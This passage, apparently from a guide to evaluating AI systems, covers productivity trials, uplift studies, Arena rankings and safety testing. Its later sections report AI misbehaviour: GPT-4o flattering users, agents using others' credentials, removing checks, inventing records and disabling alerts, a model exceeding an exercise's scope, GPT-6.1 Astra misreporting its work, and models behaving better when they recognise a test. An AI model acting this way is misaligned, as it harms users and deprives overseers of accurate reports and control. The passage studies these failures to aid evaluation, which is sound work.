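The 19% figure accounts for differences in task difficulty. On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but by chance the tasks in that group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The estimate was imprecise because there were so few developers, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

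The developers recorded their own times, so the trial did depend on one kind of self-report. But reporting how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken if done another way. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, and misjudged only the effect of AI. That effect may have been hard to judge because AI changed how they spent their time. Screen recordings show that they spent less of it writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing the AI's output.

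Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar error on tasks that take less than five minutes. People predicted that a chatbot would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, which was not statistically significant. They accurately predicted how long they would take alone (99 seconds; the actual time was 93.7), but they predicted 43.3 seconds with the chatbot, half the actual 86.2. Just writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds. On the easiest tasks, people were 10 seconds slower with the chatbot.

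Experience didn't correct the error in another of Yu and colleagues' experiments. People who had just done two tasks with AI believed more strongly in its speed than people who had done them alone, and chose it more often for the next tasks. Some of this belief may come from simply thinking that an AI is helping. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a placebo study, people expected to do better when they thought an AI was assisting them, and most reported noticing its support.

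People can overestimate or underestimate the benefit, so subtracting a fixed amount from their estimates won't correct them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which programmers finished a small standard task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

### What METR found when it tried again

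The 19% slowdown is now a historical finding about the tools of early 2025 and developers who knew large, demanding projects very well. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it at the time. In August 2025 METR started a follow-up with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks.

METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the ten returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than these estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

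The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks where AI helps greatly out of a trial can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if she leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no benefit.

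Task time had also become harder to define. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Some attempted different work when they had AI, or finished the same work to a different standard. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR is considering several other designs, all with drawbacks. If it sets the tasks itself, developers can't hold any back, but the work is less realistic. If it assigns each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, the choice of tasks matters less, but even more people may refuse to join, and the results are less precise.

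The 2025 trial is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down. But in its May 2026 survey of AI users, METR treats self-reports as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap and can address questions that researchers can't otherwise study. Self-reports can also capture effort, which timing a task doesn't measure. Some of the developers in the 2025 trial found working with AI less effortful, which is a reasonable motive for using it even if the work takes somewhat longer.

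### Measuring help to novices

Some safety decisions depend on how much AI helps people who lack expertise, which researchers call uplift. A model's score on expert questions is a poor measure of uplift, because a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only, with AI tools blocked. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples from both groups so that the assessors could not tell who had used AI.

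Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial provided little evidence about whether AI helped people complete them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

By tracking intermediate steps as well as whether people finished, the researchers found evidence of a benefit that they would otherwise have missed. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. In a model fitted afterwards to all the tasks, success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best interpretation is that AI helped modestly, though it may not have helped at all.

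Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial may still understate what AI could do for a more skilled user, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image.

The size of the benefit also depends on the kind of work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this trial with one that used tasks people could do entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

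In a later trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including the somewhat newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most differences between participants with and without AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest challenge, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Half of those with AI met refusals, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Hong and colleagues had used models without the usual safety filters, which makes the two trials hard to compare.

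Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Aliases hid which model each person used. The differences between the models were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

It is hard to run large trials fast enough to keep up with new releases. In its lessons from the laboratory trial (2026), METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do.

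### A trial that a small organisation can run

A comparison of ordinary office work doesn't require a laboratory or a large budget. Suppose the clinic manager wants to know whether the chatbot helps her four receptionists answer administrative messages. The figures in this example are invented.

The manager takes the next 240 administrative messages in the order they arrive, so that nobody can hold back the awkward ones. Each receptionist gets 60, and a shuffled list assigns 30 to "chatbot" and 30 to "no chatbot". Because every receptionist works both ways, a fast one can't make either method look better. For the "no chatbot" messages, which are the control, they work as they do now, with the policy sheet and old replies. If the manager were choosing between two chatbots, the control would be the other chatbot, and she could hide the names.

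Each message counts towards the condition listed for it, even if the receptionist ignored the chatbot's draft. Otherwise, if receptionists gave up on the chatbot whenever a message was difficult, only the easy messages would count towards its results.

The software records the time from opening a message to finishing the reply. A manager from another clinic marks every reply against the policy sheet, without knowing how the receptionist wrote it. She also guesses which replies involved the chatbot. If she is right much more than half the time, she can tell from their style, and her marks may reflect her opinion of chatbots. Patients receive the replies only after the clinic manager has checked them.

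The receptionists separately forecast the time saving before the trial, then estimate it afterwards, before they see any results. Finally, the manager gives the chatbot the full text of the 120 messages from the chatbot condition and has its unedited replies marked in the same way.

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per message | 6.0 minutes | 5.1 minutes | – |
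| Correct replies | 108 of 120 (90%) | 102 of 120 (85%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Time saved, as estimated by receptionists | – | 2 minutes | – |

The chatbot saved 0.9 minutes per message. If the times in each condition have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the 95% interval is 0.9 ± 1.96 × √(3²/120 + 3²/120), or about 0.1 to 1.7 minutes. The clinic receives 200 such messages a week, so the best estimate is a saving of three hours a week. An estimate based on the receptionists' impression would be nearly seven hours.

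Wrong replies rose from 10% to 15%, which would mean ten more a week. If each takes 20 minutes to correct, the extra work would take 200 minutes, more than the 180 the chatbot saves. But the increase could be due to chance, because its uncertainty interval runs from about 3 percentage points fewer errors to 13 more. The manager would need about 680 messages in each condition to detect a real difference of this size reliably, according to the formula for comparing two failure rates.

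She can improve things sooner than that. The chatbot alone got 95% right, so she reads the 18 wrong replies from the chatbot condition and finds that in ten of them the receptionist had typed a short summary that left out something important. She can have the software pass on every message in full and then repeat the trial.

The clinic manager's trial measures only speed and accuracy. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, programmers who used AI while learning a new code library understood it less well afterwards than those who learned without AI. If the manager worries that her receptionists will forget the clinic's rules, she has to test them later without the chatbot.

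She may also want to know whether the chatbot is better at writing first drafts or at improving the receptionists' own. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, separated these two effects in a study of novices' plans for misuse. One group used a model from the start, while another worked without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. No group revised without the model, so some of the second day's improvement could have come from rereading the plans. The manager can avoid this by having receptionists revise half of their drafts with the chatbot and half without it.

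Her results also would not apply to patients who use the chatbot directly, because they don't know the clinic's rules and may leave out more information than a receptionist does. To study those patients, she would have to randomly assign them to the chatbot or the usual leaflet and record whether they arrived properly prepared. She would need about 330 patients in each group to detect a rise from 65% to 75% in the share who arrived prepared.

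## Pooling the votes and ratings of many users

A public website can collect millions of informal judgements, whereas few organisations can recruit 330 patients for each group in a trial. The best-known site of this kind is Arena, where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed it LMArena, then Arena. AI companies use its rankings to market their models. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that a funding round in January 2026 valued the company at $1.7 billion.

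Each vote is an informal test, since the visitor makes up the question and judges the answers by impression. But the site has fixed rules for showing answers and counting votes. Whether the total is a sound evaluation depends on the kind of errors in the votes, because a large number of votes mostly cancels out errors that differ from person to person but doesn't remove errors that most people share.

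### From votes to scores

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the procedure:

1. A visitor types a prompt of her own, and the site sends it to two models that it has chosen.
2. The two answers appear side by side without the models' names. If she can't decide yet, she can continue the conversation.
3. She votes for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad".
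4. The site then reveals the names. It filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker, because those votes may not be blind.
5. Software turns all the votes into one score per model.

Visitors only compare answers, because strangers would use a marking scale in different ways.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports players. It gives each model a score R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

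P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Suppose A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400. Then 10^(−100/400) is 0.56, and A should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%, of the votes between them. Conversely, if A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, the scores that fit best are 100 points apart. A tie, or a vote that both are bad, counts as half a win for each model.

With many models, no set of scores fits every pair exactly, so the software finds the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. It can then compare two models that no user has voted on as a pair. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76% of the time.

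| Gap in points | Votes the higher model should win | Head-to-head votes needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 31 | 54.4% | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 200 | 76.0% | about 30 |

The last column uses the same 5% level and 80% power as the earlier calculations for failure rates, and ignores ties.

In mid-October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's ranking with 1,525 points, 31 more than the tenth-place model, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). One person would have to compare these two models about 1,000 times to tell reliably which one she preferred. Arena can detect such small differences, but most users could ignore them.

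The formula is less accurate for closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that picked a winner, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. The likely reason is that similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters agree more about which is better. Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but someone deciding whether to upgrade to a new version should look at the direct votes between the two versions.

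### What a large crowd corrects

Pooling greatly reduces errors due to chance. If two models are equally good, some users will see one as better by luck alone, and about as many will see the other as better, so thousands of votes combined will be close to a tie.

Hiding the models' names removes most of the effect of a brand's reputation, but some people can still recognise a model from the way it writes. Researchers have shown that an attacker could use this to vote repeatedly for a chosen model.

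A crowd also asks about far more subjects than one tester would. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, and the largest made up only about 1% of them. The mix of topics still affects the result. In a small test with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of requests for film recommendations, so the two models would look almost equal if visitors asked mostly about films.

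To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of the same answers. The students didn't know which models wrote the answers, and spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters on 73% to 83% of pairs, and with each other on 79% to 90%. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

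These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4-Turbo was in every pair and was much stronger than its opponents. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, voters preferred it 76% of the time and one student 83% of the time. If they had chosen independently, they would have agreed on about 67% of pairs (0.763 × 0.825 + 0.237 × 0.175, ignoring ties), compared with the 74% on which they actually agreed. The study is therefore good evidence that the crowd and the students preferred the same model overall, which is what matters for a ranking, but much weaker evidence that a visitor's vote on a particular answer is right. The students were more careful than the voters, but they weren't specialists in medicine or law.

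### Length, bold text and other matters of style

Many voters seem to like long, neatly formatted answers. This preference doesn't cancel out in a large total, so Arena tries to adjust for it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, called style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula:

odds that A beats B = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400) × e^(γz)

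Here z measures how much the two answers differ in a feature such as length, and γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The software estimates γ and the scores together from the votes. It divides the difference in length by the total length of the two answers, so 500 words against 520 counts as nearly equal, but 20 against 40 counts as a large difference. Other terms cover headings, lists and bold text.

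Length had the strongest link to winning. Arena's 2024 estimate of γ for length was 0.249, with z in standard deviations. If two models have equal scores and one gives an answer one standard deviation longer, that model has a 56% chance of winning (odds of 1.28 to 1). This equals a lead of about 43 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in October 2026. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

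In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, measuring only the text visible when each person voted. In their full analysis, a one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold text went with 11.0% higher odds of winning, equivalent to raising a 50% chance to 52.6%. Varied vocabulary had a stronger link, with 16.8% higher odds.

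These effects are small for a single vote, but they change a ranking a lot when its scores are close together. Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places.

Neither study shows that the adjusted ranking is the true one. A longer answer may win because it includes a necessary explanation, in which case adjusting for length removes part of what made it better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side. This is sensible, because if a model ranks high on both, formatting is probably not the reason. To find out how much bold text itself matters, researchers would have to show people the same answers with and without it.

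*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, autumn 2026) illustrates the problem. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same starting point, and people then compared the models blind. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. The agents then received the votes and trained their models further. The model that gained most went from 207 points behind a reference model made by NVIDIA to 35 points behind, while its typical answer grew from 61 tokens (word fragments) to 508. Those ratings already include style control. But 61 tokens is only a few sentences, so many of the longer answers were probably also more useful.

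### Voters who became harder to please

People often complain that a chatbot has become worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but users' standards may also have risen. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separated the two explanations by using only votes on pairs of models that had not changed, a total of 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

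For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise was almost as large after the researchers adjusted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, so harder questions probably explain little of it. Even for easy English prompts, it was 1.30 points a month. It was 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so it did not come only from new, more critical visitors. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people who share a connection.

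Voters' choices between the two models were much more stable. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell during the first months after May 2023 but didn't change in 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes. The evidence for stable rankings therefore comes mainly from 2024.

Better models didn't make voters more satisfied. The average model on Arena in August 2024 would have won about 78% of votes against the average one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that went to "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

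A company that tracks monthly satisfaction ratings could wrongly conclude that a stable product has declined. Chen and colleagues show that it can correct for this by having people rate some unchanged models in the same month. They estimated the general drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend on a model's own pairs from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An ordinary user who thinks her chatbot has become worse can do something similar by running last year's prompts again and asking a friend to show her the old and new answers without dates.

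### When two votes decide first place

A close ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place. Testing every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores.

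In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes swapped first and second place, both held by preview versions of GPT-4. In each of the two removed votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

Such upsets have a large effect because the formula changes a score more when the result is less expected. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 95% of the time, one loss lowers its score as much as 19 wins raise it. The voter may have clicked the wrong button, or may have had a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answer.

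The researchers chose the two votes for their effect, and removing two at random would almost never change the order. The result mainly shows that the two versions were practically tied, so a user who picked the "wrong" one would have lost very little. The sensitivity is a much bigger problem for anyone who treats first place as a prize. Rankings of NBA teams have the same weakness, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

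The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert raters, was harder to change. It took removing 92 of its 3,355 votes (2.7%) before a different model came first. Huang and colleagues think the expert raters and better questions are likely reasons. But MT-bench compared only six models, so the top model may just have had a larger lead.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

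Companies can also take advantage of chance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten identical versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20. To test this on the real site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

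LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It correctly noted that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that may publish the higher score benefits from that noise. LMArena's stronger objection was to the estimated size of the effect. In one place, Singh and colleagues' paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions; in another, it gives about 50 for 20 versions. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in.

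LMArena's estimate is more plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score's standard error is roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 equal versions would gain about twice that. But fresh votes remove only the gain from luck, so if a company picks the version whose style most appeals to Arena's visitors, that version will keep its advantage. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true to the extent that its visitors want the same things as the model's eventual users.

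According to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for Arena. The ordinary version did significantly worse when Meta submitted it. People who chose Llama 4 because of its original ranking therefore got a different model from the one that had been ranked.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, which they could use for training. LMArena said any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since LMArena ran the site and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on it.

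Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena promised only to mark a score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes, and only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The new votes would correct for a lucky score, but readers still wouldn't know how many versions the company had tried.

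### The GPT-4o update that users liked

An instructive failure of pooled approval happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o. This was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it got through the company's tests.

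Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

Before the release, the company ran its standard test sets, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. Finally, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

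OpenAI trusted the good numbers over a vague unease about the model and completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and users' feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

A bigger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. The small one seems to have measured correctly that people liked the update, and a million more users would only have made that measurement more precise. The mistake was to treat users' approval as evidence that the model was good for them. A user told that her plan to quit her job is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, months before she learns whether the advice was bad. OpenAI also didn't require new versions to pass a test for flattery.

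The testers informally noticed something that none of the numbers had shown. They were well placed to notice it because they designed models for a living, knew OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, and could compare the new version with earlier ones. They were no more systematic than ordinary users, but they were looking for different things.

The testers' warning was still only a hunch. Some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and flattery was not explicitly on the list of things to check. OpenAI's account covers a single case and doesn't include how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, a company that acted on every hunch would hold back most of its updates unnecessarily.

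The best response to such a hunch is to delay the release long enough to test it. For example, testers could show the model 100 bad business plans, describing each one once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model praises the plans far more often when they are described as the user's, the testers have confirmed the fault and can measure it. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and committed to blocking a release over a behaviour problem even when the A/B tests look good.

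### What a preference ranking is good for

A ranking like Arena's is a good way to make a shortlist. If the clinic manager has fifty models to choose from, she can safely drop those 200 points behind the leaders, unless they have an advantage such as a low price. Among the top ten, she should choose by price, privacy and her own tests.

She can't tell from the ranking which of the remaining models she will like best. A 64% win rate for model A over model B could mean that everyone prefers A in about two out of three cases, or that 64% of people always prefer A and the other 36% always prefer B. Anyone in that 36% should choose B, and she would learn more about whether she is one of them by trying both models on her own tasks for an hour than from a million more votes by other people.

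A high rank also doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. In the *RSI Arena* experiment, people's ratings only partly agreed with the models' progress on benchmarks (a correlation of 0.73). The model with the best score on a hard mathematics competition came eighth out of ten in the votes. Most visitors don't ask competition problems, and those who do may not check the answers.

Safety is even less visible to voters. Chiang and colleagues state that their method measures helpfulness but not safety. In *RSI Arena*, where the agents' instructions hadn't mentioned safety, one model's score on a test of harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5 after the second round of training. A visitor who asks for a recipe or a cover letter wouldn't notice the change.

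The clinic's patients also differ from Arena's visitors, who are probably mostly enthusiasts and researchers. Arena's visitors can choose between two answers, while a patient sees only one and may act on it. If the manager wants to use votes herself, she can show her receptionists pairs of unlabelled replies to real messages and ask which they would rather send. She should first remove every reply that contradicts the policy sheet, so that the receptionists don't vote for a wrong answer because of its pleasant tone.

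## Judging whether a system is safe

Suppose the clinic's chatbot has been answering patients for six months. "We've used it for months," the manager says, "and it has never done anything dangerous." Many people judge chatbots this way. Her statement may well be true, but to conclude that the chatbot is safe, she also has to assume that:

- if the chatbot had a dangerous ability, it would have shown it;
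- six months at one clinic is long enough for a rare fault to appear;
- a system that is harmless in conversation is also harmless when it can use tools;
- the chatbot behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test;
- nothing dangerous happened out of her sight, including at the company that made the model.

A record without incidents is still evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the fault was to show up if it existed. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot has a fault that makes it insult one patient in 500. A chatbot with that fault would get through 1,500 conversations without an insult only 5% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability from 20% to about 1%. Now suppose the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot would give a patient's details to a stranger who spent an hour trying to get them. If no stranger tried,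 the record would be clean whether or not the chatbot had this fault, so the probability stays at 20%.

### A refusal can hide an ability

When a chatbot declines a request, a user usually can't tell whether the model is unable to do the task, whether it was trained to decline, or whether a separate filter blocked the answer.

A model can behave very differently with and without safeguards, as Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) illustrates. The company tested whether its models could run an influence operation, a coordinated effort to manipulate public opinion with fake personas and content, without a person prompting each step. With safeguards and training, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half, though they would still have needed substantial human direction to run a real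 campaign. Anyone who tried only the versions with safeguards would have seen much the same refusals from these two models as from far less capable ones.

A broken safeguard does little harm if the model lacks the dangerous ability, but if the model has it, safety depends on the safeguards working for every user, every day. Specialists therefore test versions without safeguards, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial with novices. Poor performance is reassuring only if the testers tried thoroughly to draw out the ability and the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

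These tests need people who know the dangerous subject. Someone without training in biology may be alarmed by facts from a school textbook, or miss the one detail in an answer that matters. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends that subject experts identify the realistic risks and define an appropriate response, while measurement specialists decide how to sample and score the answers.

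Counting refusals is a poor measure of safety even for the public version of a system. A chatbot that refused every message about suicide would get a perfect refusal score but leave a person in crisis without help. Anthropic's election test avoids this problem by pairing 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would score 50%. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

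In simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, the scores fell to 94% and 90%. The requests also differed, so the drop isn't purely an effect of longer conversations. But it fits Anthropic's advice that a model may handle a first message well and respond badly by the fifth. The clinic manager's three requests for another patient's appointment times were all first messages.

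### Searching for rare faults

A run of 1,500 conversations without a fault is compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a fault rate of one in 500. This estimate applies only to the kinds of conversation that the clinic's patients have. Specialists can run more trials and search for the situations in which a fault is most likely.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor agents", AI systems that look for misbehaviour in another model. An auditor changes a task or its surroundings, watches what the model does and adapts its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

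Like trick questions, such a search can show that a fault exists but not how often users will encounter it. To get closer to real use, OpenAI also has different models continue real conversations from the same point, after removing identifying details. This allows a fair comparison between models but can miss a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. OpenAI uses both methods and also monitors its models in use.

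### What an agent does with its tools

A chatbot without tools can do harm only through what people do with its answers, but an agent can delete a file or log in to someone else's account before anyone reads its output. An agent also takes many steps on its own. If it oversteps its permissions in one step in 1,000, and the steps are independent, it will do so at least once in 18% of tasks with 200 steps. Someone who chats with the same model and reads each reply would rarely see anything wrong.

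Agents sometimes overstep because they misread an instruction. A user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as including monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A chatbot that misread the same instruction could only have given a confused reply.

A test by UK AISI, examined in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), had more serious consequences. In this security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

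That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The figure comes from one exercise under unusual settings, so the same rate should not be expected from an agent that files invoices. But no number of pleasant conversations with the model would have revealed the problem. The incident also shows that testing without safeguards is itself risky. Anthropic has since stopped running many of its evaluations that give models internet access.

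Test results from long agent tasks can also change a company's decision to release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it reported its work to the user.

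An informal tester might well have preferred this model, which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes as more capable on complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing a task. The tester would have seen finished work and a summary of how the model had done it, but the summary was among the things she couldn't rely on. To find the fault, an evaluator has to compare the summary with a log of the model's actions.

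Jain described a trade-off in which an agent that pushes through obstacles is useful, but may also push through those that someone put there on purpose. The decision is good evidence that internal tests can detect when a model gets worse, and that OpenAI acted on the results, although it had not acted on its testers' unease about GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence about the models that pass, since OpenAI designs the tests and sets the passing standard itself.

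### Models that recognise a test

The clinic manager posed as a stranger and asked for another patient's appointment times. A capable model could easily guess that this was a test. If it behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, her result is too favourable.

Professional evaluators have the same difficulty, and it grows as models improve. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that models now understand their situation so well that researchers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they think nobody is watching. OpenAI says models are getting better at spotting invented data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Newer models may therefore recognise a test that earlier ones did not.

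Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. OpenAI studied models that often "metagame", meaning they reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though the rates were inaccurate. The study concerned warnings, and tests of a different behaviour could make models look better than they are.

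Specialists try to make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real work. They also read the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes mentions that it suspects a test, though a model may recognise a test without writing so. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to raw reasoning, internal models and non-public information from AI companies, none of which an ordinary user can see.

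Researchers can therefore also look at activity inside the network. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers identified patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more in some tests. This suggests that recognising the tests had improved its results, but suppressing the patterns may also have changed the model in other ways.

The manager's six months of logs are better evidence of how the clinic's chatbot handles routine messages than a staged test would be. The patients who write to it want to know when to arrive, so their conversations show how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

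### What happens out of sight

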